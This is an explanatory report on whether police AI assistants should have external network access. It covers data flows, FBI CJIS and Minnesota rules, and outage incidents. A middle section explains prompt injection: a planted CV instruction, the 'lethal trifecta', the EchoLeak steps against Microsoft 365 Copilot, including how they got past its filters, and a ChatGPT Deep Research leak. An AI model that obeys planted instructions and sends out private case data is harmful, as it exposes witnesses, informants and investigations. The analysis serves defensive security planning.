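# Keeping police AI tools offline: why IT security may forbid external network access, and how the decision is made

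## What it means to keep a police AI tool offline

Police forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to summarise case files, search evidence and answer questions about procedure. Some of these tools run on a supplier's computers, and officers reach them over the internet. Others are offline, which means they run on the force's own machines and have no network path to any system that the police do not run. A force's IT security team may require a tool to be offline, or it may allow some connections and refuse others.

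An investigator might ask for an AI assistant that can summarise case files and search the web, for instance to check whether a company a witness mentioned is still trading. IT security might approve the summaries but refuse the web search.

Neither request is unusual. Detectives often have more jail calls, interviews, photos and old files than they can review, as Axios reported in *AI is reshaping police detective work, starting with cold cases* (2026). South Yorkshire Police has a prototype that summarises case files, builds timelines and flags contradictions between interviews. The project team forecasts that a finished version could halve the time officers spend preparing files, according to the Police STAR Fund, a British fund for police science that paid for the work. Austria's interior ministry gave selected staff a chatbot that answered from its internal guide to criminal investigation,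 and some of them asked for public internet data as well. *SecuredGPT*, the project report from the Austrian research promotion agency FFG, lists 55 pieces of feedback, about 15% of which pointed to missing data of some kind. The developers responded by adding public sources, mainly Wikipedia.

### The parts of the tool

The investigator sees a single chat window, but the system behind it includes a model, a computer that runs the model, a document search, links to police databases and, in some products, a set of software tools.

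A hosted model produces its text on a supplier's computers, which officers reach over a network, so every page it summarises has to be sent there. Users can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model (the numbers set by training) and run it on their own computers, which civil servants call self-hosting. Britain's Department for Business and Trade turned to self-hosting because staff wanted both tight security and powerful models for work such as analysing consultation responses, as the department explains in *Using self-hosted large language models (LLMs) securely in government* (2025).

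How much computing power a force needs depends on the model. Magnet Forensics, which sells software for examining seized devices, built its offline assistant to run on a standard workstation processor, according to its *Making Magnet Copilot's AI capabilities available offline*. The Austrian project chose a much larger model, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1, and planned for one to four Nvidia A100s, which are data-centre graphics processors. *The Privacy-First AI Stack*, the Complex Social Interactions Lab's guide for police who want to run models locally, recommends the same size of Llama 3.1 for summarising reports.

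Language models don't contain the investigator's case files, so the document search has to supply them. When an administrator uploads a document to SecuredGPT, the software extracts the text, cuts it into passages and converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When an officer asks a question, the software converts the question in the same way, looks for passages with similar vectors and matching keywords, and uses a second model to rank the results. The language model then writes an answer from the question and the best passages. All of this can run on one machine, or the developers can spread the parts over several servers, in which case each step crosses a network.

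Database links give the search access to live police records. The South Yorkshire team, for example, built its prototype around Connect, the force's records management system. Software tools are programs the model can call on, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. An AI system that acts through such tools, as well as producing text, is an agent. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory is developing one called Amulet with Counter Terrorism Policing. In Amulet, a language model coordinates datasets, analysis tools and other software services for an analyst. Its developers have tested Amulet with smaller models that run locally, the Police STAR Fund reports, so an agent need not depend on a hosted model.

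| Part | Works without an external connection if | Needs one if |
|---|---|---|
| Model | it is open-weight and runs on police computers | it is a hosted model |
| Computer | the force runs and maintains it | a cloud company runs it, or the supplier maintains it remotely |
| Document search | documents and vectors stay on police machines | a supplier's server stores or converts them |
| Database links | the database is on the police network | an outside company runs the database |
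| Software tools | they work only on local files and systems | they open web pages, send messages or call outside services |

Summarising case files can stay entirely in the middle column, unlike searching the live web, but only if the model runs in-house. With an externally hosted model, summarising a case sends whole files out of the building, while a web search sends only a few words. A security team that approved the summaries without asking where the model runs could therefore allow the larger of the two data flows.

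### Four levels of connection

The strictest way to keep a tool offline is to air-gap it, which means it has no physical connection to any other network and data moves only on media that somebody carries, such as a disk. Octostar, a supplier of analysis software, sells police an appliance for air-gapped sites and, in its own description of the product in *Law Enforcement*, states that the appliance does all AI processing locally. Octostar also advertises that its software reads from records and custody systems, but with an air gap somebody has to copy those records and carry them across.

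At the next level up, the tool has no external connection but can reach the force's own systems over the police network. The Austrian ministry intended this for SecuredGPT, which was eventually to run on hardware at the ministry's own premises.

The pilot was less strict and is a fair example of a restricted connection, which allows external traffic only for named destinations and purposes. During the pilot, the chatbot ran on servers that its developer, Cortecs, rented from the European hosting firm Scaleway. A firewall admitted only connections from the ministry's network addresses, and users needed a second proof of identity besides a password. The project ruled out Microsoft, Amazon and Google as hosts because American law can oblige them to hand over data. A security team has to set rules for both incoming and outgoing connections, because limiting who may reach a server does not by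 itself limit what the server may reach.

The fourth level is open internet access. An officer who pastes a statement into a public chatbot is working at this level, often without the IT department's knowledge. Police1's *Shadow AI risks in policing* (2026) warns that this creates security and legal risks. Veritone, which sponsored the article, sells AI software to police and so has an interest in the warning, though that does not invalidate it.

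Officials who describe a police tool as offline usually mean the second level. This level is practical because a case assistant needs to read the case to be useful, and the case is stored in a records system on the police network. If the assistant were air-gapped, staff would have to copy over every new statement by hand.

Official language can be looser still. The Minnesota Bureau of Criminal Apprehension, which runs the state's criminal justice data network, defines an agency's criminal justice environment as "isolated infrastructure" but includes hosted cloud services in it. The South Yorkshire team describes its approach as bringing AI to the data instead of sending the data to outside platforms. Its developer, Fuzzy Labs, adds that the prototype runs entirely in the police's Microsoft Azure tenancy, a walled-off share of Microsoft's cloud. The police control that share, but Microsoft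 runs the computers, so by the definitions used here the tool has a restricted connection and is not offline. Humberside Police tested a chatbot called Cecil that used no external or public data, according to UKTN's *Yorkshire police force declares successful AI trial results* (2025). That describes only the material Cecil draws on for its answers, and the model behind such a chatbot could run anywhere.

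### Four flows

Many arguments between investigators and IT departments arise because the term "external access" is vague. It covers four data flows, and a team can object to one while accepting the rest.

**Data going out** includes the case file that a hosted model summarises and the words of a web search. When someone searches for a suspect's name from a police network, the search company learns that the police may be interested in that person. The amount of data sent can be small. Magnet's offline software still needs the internet for one function, checking whether a video is authentic. The video stays on the examiner's machine, and only its metadata (descriptive information about the file) goes to an outside server. A force may accept that even if it would never upload the video.

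An AI tool may take in web pages, software updates and new models from outside. Even an offline tool needs some route for incoming files, because models are soon replaced. Between the Austrian project's market survey in June 2024 and its pilot that September, Meta released Llama 3.1, and the developers switched to it because it did better on their tests than the model they had picked. The particular danger for AI is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material the AI reads and the AI follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. A web page or a seized phone could contain an instruction, hidden from human readers, to leave a certain person out of the AI's summary. Refusing web access therefore removes the largest source of hostile text, but other material, such as data from seized phones, can still contain it.

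A supplier's engineers log in remotely to repair, update and monitor what they have sold. In the Austrian pilot, Cortecs acted as administrator and loaded the ministry's documents, which gave an outside company access to internal police guidance. *Towards a responsible innovation* describes a different arrangement, a "data airlock" that the Australian Federal Police has worked on. Researchers put their algorithms into an isolated environment and run them against police data there, without ever having access to the data.

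Besides fetching information, an AI agent may be able to send emails, submit forms on websites or change database entries, depending on its permissions. Removing its external connection stops it from acting on systems outside the force, but it can still alter any police records it has permission to change.

The Complex Social Interactions Lab promises agencies "absolute custody" of their evidence if they run models locally. That promise is too strong, because running a model locally only controls where the model's input goes. This is part of the first flow, and the other three still need to be dealt with. The investigator's web search opens two flows, since a query has to go out before a page can come in. It does not require a supplier's engineer to log in, and the assistant can be limited to reading.

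### What the security team is trying to protect

Security specialists divide their aims into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to see information can see it. If an AI assistant sends a protected witness's new address to a hosted model, people outside the force may be able to read it. The College of Policing sets standards for police in England and Wales. Its *Scoping, risk and commissioning* (2025) lists unlawful disclosure of sensitive force data among the risks that AI makes worse, especially with language models.

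Integrity means that information stays accurate and that the force can trace any change to it. Europol, the EU's police agency, allegedly failed to ensure this in its Computer Forensic Network, which held material from investigations. Biometric Update's *Europol operated 'shadow' IT systems without data safeguards* reports a press investigation's finding that the network did not track who viewed or modified the data. Europol rejects part of the story. It told reporters that it had been open with the EU's privacy watchdog and that the claim of hidden systems misrepresents the facts, according to Computer Weekly's *They protect the law while breaking it*. If the finding about tracking is right, a defence lawyer could fairly ask how anyone knows that a file is unaltered, and disconnecting the system from the internet would not answer that question.

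Keeping a tool offline can help or harm its availability, which means whether it works when someone needs it. If the supplier's service fails when a detective has until the evening to send a file to the prosecutor, an offline assistant would carry on working. But if the force's own server fails, a supplier with remote access might repair it within the hour, while one without it has to send somebody.

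### Who decides

In the United States, what it means to keep a police AI tool offline depends on whether the tool handles criminal justice information (CJI), the data such as criminal histories and biometrics that the FBI's systems supply to police. The FBI's security policy sets the minimum protection for CJI. One agency in each state is responsible to the FBI for compliance; in Minnesota it is the Bureau of Criminal Apprehension. The Bureau's information security officer must ensure that police agencies comply, and the Bureau audits those with direct access to its systems at least every three years. The head of each police agency must appoint a Local Agency Security Officer, who documents how equipment connects to the state system, ensures that the protections work and helps report incidents to the state.

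So the local officer is likely to be the one who turns down the investigator's web search, but the officer's approval may not be enough to allow it. States can add stricter rules to the FBI's, and Minnesota screens suppliers before their AI products may connect to its systems.

British forces make more of the decision themselves. The College of Policing advises each force to have its information security team research the proposed tool, including how its data moves, and then lead a risk assessment. Data protection officers separately assess how the tool would affect personal data. The Police Digital Service, a national body, gives advice on information security and was developing a standard AI risk assessment when the College published its guidance in June 2025. The College suggests scoring each risk by its likelihood and the harm it would do, so that a force can decide in advance which risks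 to accept and which to avoid.

In Germany policing belongs mainly to the states, so no single national office approves connections for every force. Several states use versions of Gotham, an analysis platform from the American company Palantir, and opponents are challenging its use on constitutional grounds, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI Justice Atlas Germany* (2026). The Constitutional Court has already set strict requirements for surveillance powers that involve AI. A German security team that is satisfied with a tool's network security may therefore still have to ask whether the law allows the analysis.

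## Which rules govern the tool's data, and whether they require isolation

The FBI does not require American police to keep an AI tool offline, even if the tool handles criminal justice information (CJI). It does control how police may connect the tool to outside systems, and it prohibits some connections altogether. States can add their own rules, and each police agency can be stricter still. When a security officer tells an investigator that "the rules" forbid web access, the officer may therefore mean a federal rule, a state rule or a decision by the agency's own IT department.

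### When the FBI's policy applies

The FBI's *Criminal Justice Information Services (CJIS) Security Policy* (2024) covers everyone who has access to criminal justice information or runs a system that processes, stores or transmits it. The policy usually applies to an assistant that summarises case files, because they often contain criminal histories. It does not apply to an assistant that only answers questions from a procedure manual, unless an officer pastes in someone's criminal history.

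The FBI describes its policy as independent of architecture, so the same protections apply whether the CJI is stored on a server in the police station or in a cloud company's data centre. The policy also lets agencies take a risk-based approach, on the grounds that agencies with different resources may reasonably handle the same risk differently.

The current version, 6.1, came out in June 2026. It corrects and adds to version 6.0, which the FBI issued in December 2024. The California Department of Justice's *Information Bulletin 2026-ISRS-001* (2026) summarizes the new version for the state's police. The highlights it lists include changes on encryption, training and incident reports, but none to the four controls that matter most for external connections, so the wording of version 6.0 is still a good guide to those.

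Auditors may be using an older version of the policy. In May 2026, the Texas Department of Public Safety's web page *CJIS Policy & Documents* still listed version 5.9.5, from July 2024, as the one used for all audits in Texas. To find out what the agency must comply with, a security officer should ask the state which version its auditors apply.

The FBI is also phasing in enforcement, with each control given a priority from 1 to 4. Since October 2024 it has been able to penalise agencies that fail a priority 1 control or a requirement that predates the rewrite. The remaining requirements become enforceable in October 2027. *CJIS Security Policy Modernization*, written by an International Association of Chiefs of Police working group for Police Chief Magazine, lists the priority 1 controls, which include boundary protection, information flow and the use of external systems. The fourth important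 control, on exchanging information, has priority 2 but predates the rewrite, so auditors can already enforce it.

### Four controls on external connections

**Boundary protection (SC-7)** covers the points where a police network meets other networks. The FBI modelled its controls on a catalogue from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body. NIST's wording for this control is reproduced in *System and Communications Protection* from FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services for government use. Under that wording, an organisation may connect to external networks only through managed interfaces (points with protective devices such as firewalls), where it must monitor and control traffic.

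The FBI's own version requires agencies to deny traffic by default and allow it by exception. It also has them route traffic through authenticated proxy servers, which fetch web pages for users so that the agency can filter and record the requests. These rules would be unnecessary if the FBI meant to forbid external connections.

**Information flow enforcement (AC-4)** governs what may cross the boundary. The FBI requires agencies to do three things:

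- stop CJI from crossing a public network unencrypted;
- block outside traffic that claims to come from inside the agency;
- refuse any web request that does not come from a boundary device the agency controls, such as a proxy or firewall.

An AI assistant can search the web and still satisfy all three requirements if its requests go through the agency's proxy. An assistant that connects directly to a search engine would fail the third. Encryption protects a query only on its way to the search company, which decrypts it on arrival and can read it.

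**Use of external systems (AC-20)** covers systems that the agency uses but whose security it does not directly control. The FBI includes systems that contractors manage. Before staff may use an external system for the agency's information, the agency must either verify that the system has the required protections or hold an approved agreement with the organisation that hosts it. The FBI accepts several methods of verification, including independent assessments and formal statements of compliance, depending on how much confidence the agency needs.

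This control is the main obstacle to putting CJI into a public chatbot. An officer who opens a free account has not verified the supplier's security, and the agency has no agreement with the supplier. The FBI also lists a ban on using publicly accessible systems for CJI, but joins it with "or" to the duty to write a policy on external systems, so an agency could argue that it needs only one of the two. That argument wouldn't help the officer, because the requirement for verification or an agreement is separate.

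In its notes on AC-20, the FBI expressly allows agencies to prohibit any type of external system, so an agency may refuse every hosted model.

**Information exchange (CA-3)** requires the agency to approve and manage each exchange of information with an external system. Each exchange agreement must document how the two systems connect, what protections apply, who is responsible for them and how sensitive the information is. The agency must review the agreement at least every three years, or sooner if the responsibilities or signatories change. A supplier could replace the model behind a hosted service several times in that period without triggering an early review, so an agency that wants to be told about new models should require notice in the contract.

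The FBI lists connections to internet providers, web-based services and cloud services among the exchanges this control covers. It tells agencies to consider the extra risk of connecting to a system with different security requirements, and lets the authorising official decide what protection is enough.

The policy also gives a security team grounds to refuse unnecessary connections. Its least functionality control (CM-7) requires agencies to configure systems to provide only essential capabilities and to restrict network services that are not required. If an investigator can check whether a company is still trading in a browser on another computer, the security team may reasonably ask why the assistant needs web access too. The investigator's best reply is to show how much time the feature would save, because the FBI bases what counts as essential on the agency's operational requirements.

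### Where a cloud company may keep CJI

The FBI allows police to store CJI in the cloud, but the data centre must be inside the United States, its territories, tribal lands or Canada. It must also be under the legal authority of an American state, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police or another member of the Advisory Policy Board, which approves the FBI's policy. Both restrictions apply even if the data is encrypted. They come from SC-28, a control on stored information, as quoted by the Minnesota Bureau of Criminal Apprehension.

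The Austrian chatbot project ruled out American hosts for a similar reason, so a hosting company that suits American police may be unacceptable to Austrian police, and vice versa.

The passage that Minnesota quotes limits where CJI may be stored, so it may not cover a supplier that runs a hosted model in Ireland, processes a case file there, returns the summary and keeps no copy. Minnesota's cloud conditions do cover this case because they apply whenever a service processes, stores or transmits CJI. In other states, a security team should ask its state agency before relying on a supplier's promise to keep nothing.

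SC-28 also protects metadata derived from unencrypted CJI. According to the Minnesota Bureau of Criminal Apprehension, agencies must protect this metadata in the same way as the CJI itself, and neither a cloud provider nor an associated company may use it for any commercial purpose. This restricts AI suppliers, which often want usage data to improve their products. For example, if a hosted assistant labels each file by type of offence, the supplier may not use those labels to develop a product for other customers. A cautious team would apply the same rule to the vectors that a document search tool creates from the records.

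Minnesota adds conditions on the supplier and its staff. The cloud service must have one of several recognised security approvals, such as FedRAMP's at the moderate or high level, or pass the Bureau's own screening. Any of the supplier's employees who can read unencrypted CJI or access the encryption keys must live and work in the United States or Canada. The Bureau recommends that the police agency hold the keys itself. If it can't, its contract must limit which of the supplier's employees can access them.

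Holding its own encryption keys protects an agency less with a hosted language model than with ordinary cloud storage. The agency can store a file that the cloud company can't read, but a conventional language model needs readable text to write a summary. The supplier's computers therefore have to decrypt the file, at least briefly, so the rules on staff with access to unencrypted CJI matter.

Police already use cloud services under these rules. Minnesota signed a statewide contract for Microsoft's office software and Azure cloud in 2016 and renewed it through 2026. Under the agreement, the Bureau makes sure that Microsoft employees with access to unencrypted CJI pass a fingerprint check and complete security training. Texas DPS lists expanded guidance on FedRAMP-approved cloud services among the main changes in version 6.1.

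A police agency can break the rules even when its supplier has been approved. The Minnesota Bureau of Criminal Apprehension warns that its screening only establishes that a supplier agrees to the rules and can meet them. It says each agency must configure the service correctly. Police Chief Magazine tells chiefs that they are responsible for their suppliers' compliance throughout a contract.

### Minnesota's rules for AI

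Minnesota added a four-clause section on AI (2.24) to its network security policy in August 2025. It covers tools "marketed as" AI, large language models in particular. The policy's definition of AI sets no minimum technical complexity, so a supplier can't avoid the rules by arguing that its model is small.

The first prohibits these tools from training on CJI or on the Bureau's non-public data. It makes no exception for models that run locally, so an agency that adjusted an open-weight model on its own criminal records would appear to break the rule even if the computer had no network connection. Searching documents and passing extracts to a model does not change the model's parameters, so an agency can let an assistant read a record to answer a question. However, it needs the supplier's assurance that nobody will later use the text for training.

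Under the second clause, agencies should not use AI to replace human judgement where there could be a significant risk to health, safety or a person's legal rights. "Should not" is weaker than the first clause's "prohibited". The second clause applies whether or not a tool is connected to a network, so an offline tool that decided whom to arrest would still go against it.

The third clause requires an AI product to pass the state's supplier screening before it connects to the Bureau. The requirement covers products that work with the Bureau's web services and products whose traffic crosses any connection to the Bureau. The screening programme is optional for other suppliers, since an agency may do the checks itself. This clause does not require screening for an AI tool that never connects to the Bureau, but the other three clauses still apply if the tool holds CJI.

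The fourth clause comes closest to requiring isolation. It calls for caution with AI tools on equipment that is connected to the state's criminal justice network and has access to CJI or other non-public data. Agencies must have protections so that data does not "unintentionally flow outside the secure perimeter of the agency". They must also make sure the tool does not bypass normal controls such as logging, encryption and user authentication.

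The clause concerns data that flows out "unintentionally", such as when an assistant sends whole documents to a supplier but the agency thought it was sending only a question. An agency that approves a hosted model, checks the supplier and sends it selected files intends that flow. Isolation is one way to prevent unintended flows. Another is a firewall that blocks everything except an approved service, provided the agency also controls what the tool sends to that service.

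The Minnesota Bureau of Criminal Apprehension sets conditions on AI rather than banning or isolating it, although the same policy imposes flat bans and isolation on other technology. The policy bans all camera hardware from the state's criminal justice network, requires agencies to keep their encryption infrastructure on an isolated network, and forbids AirDrop, Apple's wireless file-sharing feature, on devices that handle CJI. In the revision that set the AI conditions, the Bureau also added Oracle and Google to its list of cloud providers, which suggests that it expects agencies to keep using connected services.

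The camera ban is only a partial model for AI. It keeps cameras off the network that carries CJI but lets police send video to a cloud service over another network. A matching rule for AI would keep assistants off the state's criminal justice network but allow them internet access. An investigator who needs to summarise case files would probably prefer an assistant that can reach the records but not the internet.

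### Rules that still apply to an offline tool

Taking a tool offline removes some legal work. The agency no longer has to verify a host's security, sign an agreement for the connection or find out where the host keeps its data. It may also not have to encrypt some stored data. The California Department of Justice explains that the FBI's encryption rule for stored CJI applies outside physically secure locations, so it would not cover a server in a properly controlled room at the police station.

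These savings could matter a great deal to a small department. Police Chief Magazine notes that smaller agencies may lack the money and staff to put the new controls in place quickly. A department with one IT employee might refuse a hosted model because it has nobody to check the supplier, which is a sound reason even if the FBI would allow the connection. But the same department may also struggle to run its own AI server.

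Agencies have other duties even when the tool is offline. The FBI requires them to authorise and document internal connections between components that handle CJI, so an offline assistant that reads the records system needs approval for that link. Agencies must also restrict the use of their portable storage devices on external systems, which affects anyone who carries data to an air-gapped tool and then plugs the same disk in elsewhere. A supplier's engineer who comes to the station to repair the server and can read the CJI on it still has to pass the background check.

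The FBI requires agencies to update their malware protection automatically as new versions appear, which is harder to do offline. A tool on the police network could get these updates from an internal server, but an air-gapped tool cannot receive anything automatically. The security team would have to agree with its auditors on how often someone should transfer the updates manually.

### Forces outside the United States

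European police follow different laws, so the American answer does not apply to them. In the European Union, police handle personal data under national laws that implement the Law Enforcement Directive, and the AI Act adds duties for some AI systems. The main British law is Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018. A security team in either place needs legal advice on whether these laws permit a particular connection. German teams must also consider the Constitutional Court's limits on data analysis.

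South Yorkshire Police runs its prototype in Microsoft's cloud, so at least one British force has decided that it may use a connected tool with case material. This is some evidence that the law allows it, but not proof, since a force can misjudge its legal position. Austria's pilot is weaker evidence because its chatbot did not need case files.

### Which refusals are compulsory

An American security team has no choice about some requests. The table sorts the common ones for cases where the agency has approved nothing beyond what the first column describes.

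| Request | Must the team refuse? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Paste a criminal history into a public chatbot | Yes | The agency has neither verified the host's security nor signed an agreement with it |
| Store CJI in a data centre outside the United States and Canada | Yes | The FBI limits where CJI may be stored, even if it is encrypted |
| Let a supplier use metadata from CJI commercially | Yes | The FBI forbids it |
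| Let a supplier train a model on CJI | Yes in Minnesota | The state prohibits it, and other states may differ |
| Connect an unscreened AI product to the state's systems | Yes in Minnesota | The state must screen the product first |
| Let a supplier's engineer log in from India to a system that holds CJI | Yes in Minnesota | People who work on such systems must be in an approved country |
| Send case files to a hosted model that meets the federal and state conditions | No | The agency may accept or refuse the risk |
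| Search the web through the agency's proxy without sending CJI | No | The agency may accept or refuse the risk |

The investigator's original request belongs in the last row. The name of a company that a witness mentioned is not CJI, because it did not come from the FBI's systems, so the agency may allow the assistant to look it up. The agency can't allow a query that includes details from somebody's criminal history, because it has no agreement with the search company. An assistant may write its own queries after reading the case file, so a harmless question from the investigator could still produce a query that contains CJI. If the security team can't prevent this, it has a legal reason to refuse the web search; otherwise, refusing is a matter of judgement.

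The FBI lets both states and local agencies set stricter rules than its minimum. When the agency responsible for a state's compliance imposes a stricter rule, it must document the decision and keep it current. A local police agency must also keep formal written policies, including for any security rules of its own. An investigator whose request is refused can ask which written rule applies and who has the power to change it.

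## What can go wrong through a network connection

When the rules leave the choice open, as they do for the investigator's web search, the security team has to judge how much harm a connection could do. Cutting the connection prevents some kinds of harm completely and makes little difference to others. Some incidents that look like arguments for isolation could also have happened with an offline tool.

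### Data that leaves in normal use

Police who use a hosted model often send it more case material than they realise, even when there is no attack or fault. When an officer types a ten-word question, the software also sends the passages that the document search has found, which can run to several pages. Chat software usually resends the earlier conversation with each new question too, because the model keeps no memory of it. If an officer pastes in a witness statement with the first question and then asks twenty more, the supplier may receive the statement twenty-one times.

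Depending on the contract, the supplier may delete the text once the model has responded, or keep copies for weeks so that its staff can investigate faults and misuse. Each copy increases the risk of theft, and a force can't easily check that a supplier has deleted what it promised to.

A web search sends only a few words, but they can reveal a lot. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by about 650,000 users, with numbers in place of their names. New York Times reporters identified one woman from her searches. Police themselves ask search companies for such records when they investigate suspects.

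Website owners, like the search company, can learn about an investigation. When an assistant opens a web page, the site's owner can see the visitor's network address, and anyone can look up which organisation an address belongs to. If a suspect owns the company in the investigator's case and the assistant opens the company's home page from the police network, the suspect's server may record a visit from the police.

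Several searches together reveal more than each does alone. If a tool looks up two people and a warehouse within a minute, whoever holds the search log can guess that the police see a link between them, and that link might be the investigator's whole theory. An assistant that writes its own queries can make those searches in seconds and add details from the case file, whereas an officer would probably make them hours apart, if at all.

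Cutting the connection stops the tool from sending any of this information, but an officer can still reveal just as much by typing the same names into a browser. The exposure is therefore a good reason to control all of a force's web searches. It is a reason to single out the AI tool only if the tool sends queries that no officer has seen.

### Planted text that sends data out

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. It answers by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that nothing inside the model separates commands from data. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling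 the model to approve it, and the model may treat that line as an instruction from the recruiter.

An attacker can use a planted instruction to steal data only if the tool has access to private data, reads content that an outsider could have written, which is how the instruction reaches it, and can send data out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". A security team can prevent the theft by removing any one of the three.

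A case assistant needs access to both private data and untrusted text, because it reads case files full of material that suspects wrote: messages, emails, invoices, notes on a phone. Detectives can't throw away suspicious messages the way a company can, and the more hostile the author, the more they want to know what the messages say. A suspect who expects the police to seize a laptop one day could plant an instruction for the tool on it with almost no effort. The team can limit the private data, for example by letting the tool read only one case at a time, but the ability to send data out is usually the only one of the three it can remove entirely and still have a useful tool.

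Researchers at Aim Security showed in 2025 that such a theft was possible in a widely used product. Their attack, EchoLeak, worked against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads an organisation's emails and documents. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe what happened:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email that contains instructions worded like ordinary business text.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal files.
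3. Copilot follows the planted instructions, and private data goes to the attacker's server as the answer appears on the screen.

The employee doesn't have to click on anything. Microsoft had built in a detector for planted instructions, a filter on links in Copilot's answers and a list of approved destinations, but the attack got past all three. The list failed because one of the approved Microsoft services fetched pages from other addresses on request. This matters to a force planning a restricted connection, because an approved destination may pass data on to an unapproved one.

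EchoLeak was a demonstration, and there is no evidence that criminals used it. Aim Security reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft had fixed it by May 2025, a month before it became public. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US government's vulnerability database lists it as 7.5 (high). Under both ratings, an attacker needed neither an account nor any action by the victim.

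The same paper describes a related flaw in Deep Research, an agent in OpenAI's ChatGPT that users could connect to their Gmail accounts. An email with hidden text could make the agent search the inbox and send what it found to an attacker's web address. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, again with no sign of real victims. Because the agent ran on OpenAI's servers, stolen data would have left from there, and the customer's own monitoring could have missed it. A police force using a hosted agent could suffer the same kind of leak and find nothing unusual in its firewall logs.

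In EchoLeak, by contrast, the data left when the employee's software displayed the answer. A force could lose data the same way if it moves its model onto an isolated server but lets officers read the answers in a browser that can reach the internet. The browser may try to load an image from whatever address the answer contains. To prevent this, the security team must also stop the chat window from loading anything from outside.

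### Why filters are not enough

Suppliers offer filters that look for planted instructions before the model reads them. A security team might hope that a good filter would make a connection safe, as better programming did for websites. Attackers used to type database commands into web forms (SQL injection). Developers learned to send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text as a command.

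David C doubts that anyone can fix prompt injection in the same way, because a language model has no such separation to enforce, and he concludes that it may never be fully prevented. He is wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly, and he tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop the attacks altogether. Researchers are working on other defences, such as training models to prioritise their real instructions. He accepts that these can make attacks harder but advises organisations to plan for the ones that succeed.

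Even a very good filter lets something through if it is exposed to enough attacks. If a filter misses 1% of hostile documents, the chance that it catches all of 200 is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%. If the model follows whatever gets through, there is an 87% chance that at least one attack succeeds. The table gives this probability for other cases.

| Hostile documents | If the filter misses 1% | If the filter misses 0.1% |
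|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% |

To bring the risk from 200 documents below 1%, the filter could miss no more than about one in 20,000.

These figures hold only if each document is an independent attempt. If a suspect copies one sentence into 200 files, the filter will probably catch all of them or none, and the risk stays close to 1%. A suspect who varies the wording gets nearer to 200 independent attempts. Two hundred hostile documents would be a lot for one investigation, and most seized phones presumably contain none. But a force that runs the tool on every case for years could encounter that many, and one successful attempt might expose an informant.

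If data can't leave the system over a network, an attack that gets past the filter can't steal it this way, however many attacks the filter misses. This is the strongest technical argument for keeping a case assistant offline. It also fits the NCSC director's advice to rely on fixed limits on what the system can do, rather than on keeping hostile text away from the model.

Text planted in the material an offline tool reads can still distort its summaries. Isolation makes such an attack harder to refine, because the attacker gets no response from the police system and can't tell which attempts worked. But if the force uses an open-weight model, the attacker can download the same model and practise on it.

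### Intruders who come in

Outsiders can also use the connection to get into police systems. A possible case occurred in Vermont, where nearly all police use Valcour for both dispatch and case records. Late on Monday 16 November 2026, Valcour's supplier, CrossWind Technologies, warned the state of a possible security incident. Officials took Valcour offline that night, according to *Vermont officials take police dispatch and records system offline* (Flavin, 2026), or the following morning, according to a later account from the state's chief information officer. It is not yet clear whether anyone broke in.

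DysruptionHub's *Possible cyber incident disrupts CrossWind dispatch system in Vermont* (2026) reports that three days after the warning, officials had still not said whether an intruder had got in or stolen data. The precaution itself stopped the police from using Valcour. The state also isolated its own systems that were connected to Valcour, so a single warning from a supplier disrupted more than the supplier's product.

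Emergency calls still got through, and police could still check state criminal histories and national crime databases. But dispatchers in Windham County went back to paper, radio and phone, and at least three police departments lost their online reporting services. Solsaa (2026) reports in *Emergency responders turn to pen and paper during cyberthreat-related outage* that officers in Brattleboro set off for incidents knowing less about the people involved, which the police chief considers a safety concern. Valcour was still down in early December. The state hoped to have an interim system by the end of the year and was considering returning to the system Valcour had replaced.

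An AI assistant that read its records from Valcour would have lost access to them, wherever its model ran. An assistant with its own copy of the case files on police machines could have kept answering questions, but only about events up to the day of the shutdown. The state might also have isolated the assistant along with everything else connected to Valcour.

On 26 April 2023, officials in Curry County, Oregon, found that they could not reach most of the county's servers after an attack they blamed on the Royal ransomware group. Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's data until it pays. Emergency calls and police radio kept working, but the county lost access to dispatch software, warrant and licence plate checks, and jail and probation records, according to Police1's *When a cyberattack becomes a public safety incident* (2026), which cites the American cybersecurity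 agency CISA.

A month after the attack, the county still could not use its network or devices, according to a county update reproduced in *Curry County Still Working to Get Its System Online Following Ransomware Attack* (Cejnar Andrews, 2023). A few days later, Cejnar Andrews (2023) reported that staff had to rebuild the whole network and were only starting to reconnect departments at the end of May. A county official expected the work to cost residents millions of dollars, according to OPB's *Curry County computer system ‘starting from scratch’ after ransomware attack* (2023).

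The Curry County case weakens the argument that police should run everything themselves, because the servers that failed were the county's own. An AI tool on that network could easily have failed too, even with no external access. Taking a tool offline removes one way in, but intruders may still enter through an officer's email and then move across the police network. Some attacks reach even air-gapped machines through removable media.

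Organisations hit by a cyberattack often shut down their whole network. The Record's *Local governments in four states dealing with cyberattacks* describes how Suisun City, a Californian town of about 30,000 people, did this after malicious software hit its emergency call routing, police dispatch and records. Its staff sent calls through the county's dispatch centre instead. A police force that relies on an AI tool needs a similar fallback, even if that is only an officer who knows how to read the file without the tool.

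The connection that a supplier's engineers use for repairs is a particular concern because it exists to let outsiders control the machine. In November 2026 the software company ConnectWise investigated unauthorised activity involving ScreenConnect, its remote support product. The security firm Huntress had found a related toolkit on 288 computers at 48 organisations, according to IBTimes UK's *Cyberattacks and Outages in November*. ConnectWise then disabled five suspect add-ons across about 400 partner environments as a precaution, though having an add-on did not prove that anyone had broken in. That month the travel company Expedia also disclosed that attackers had reached its systems through a technology provider.

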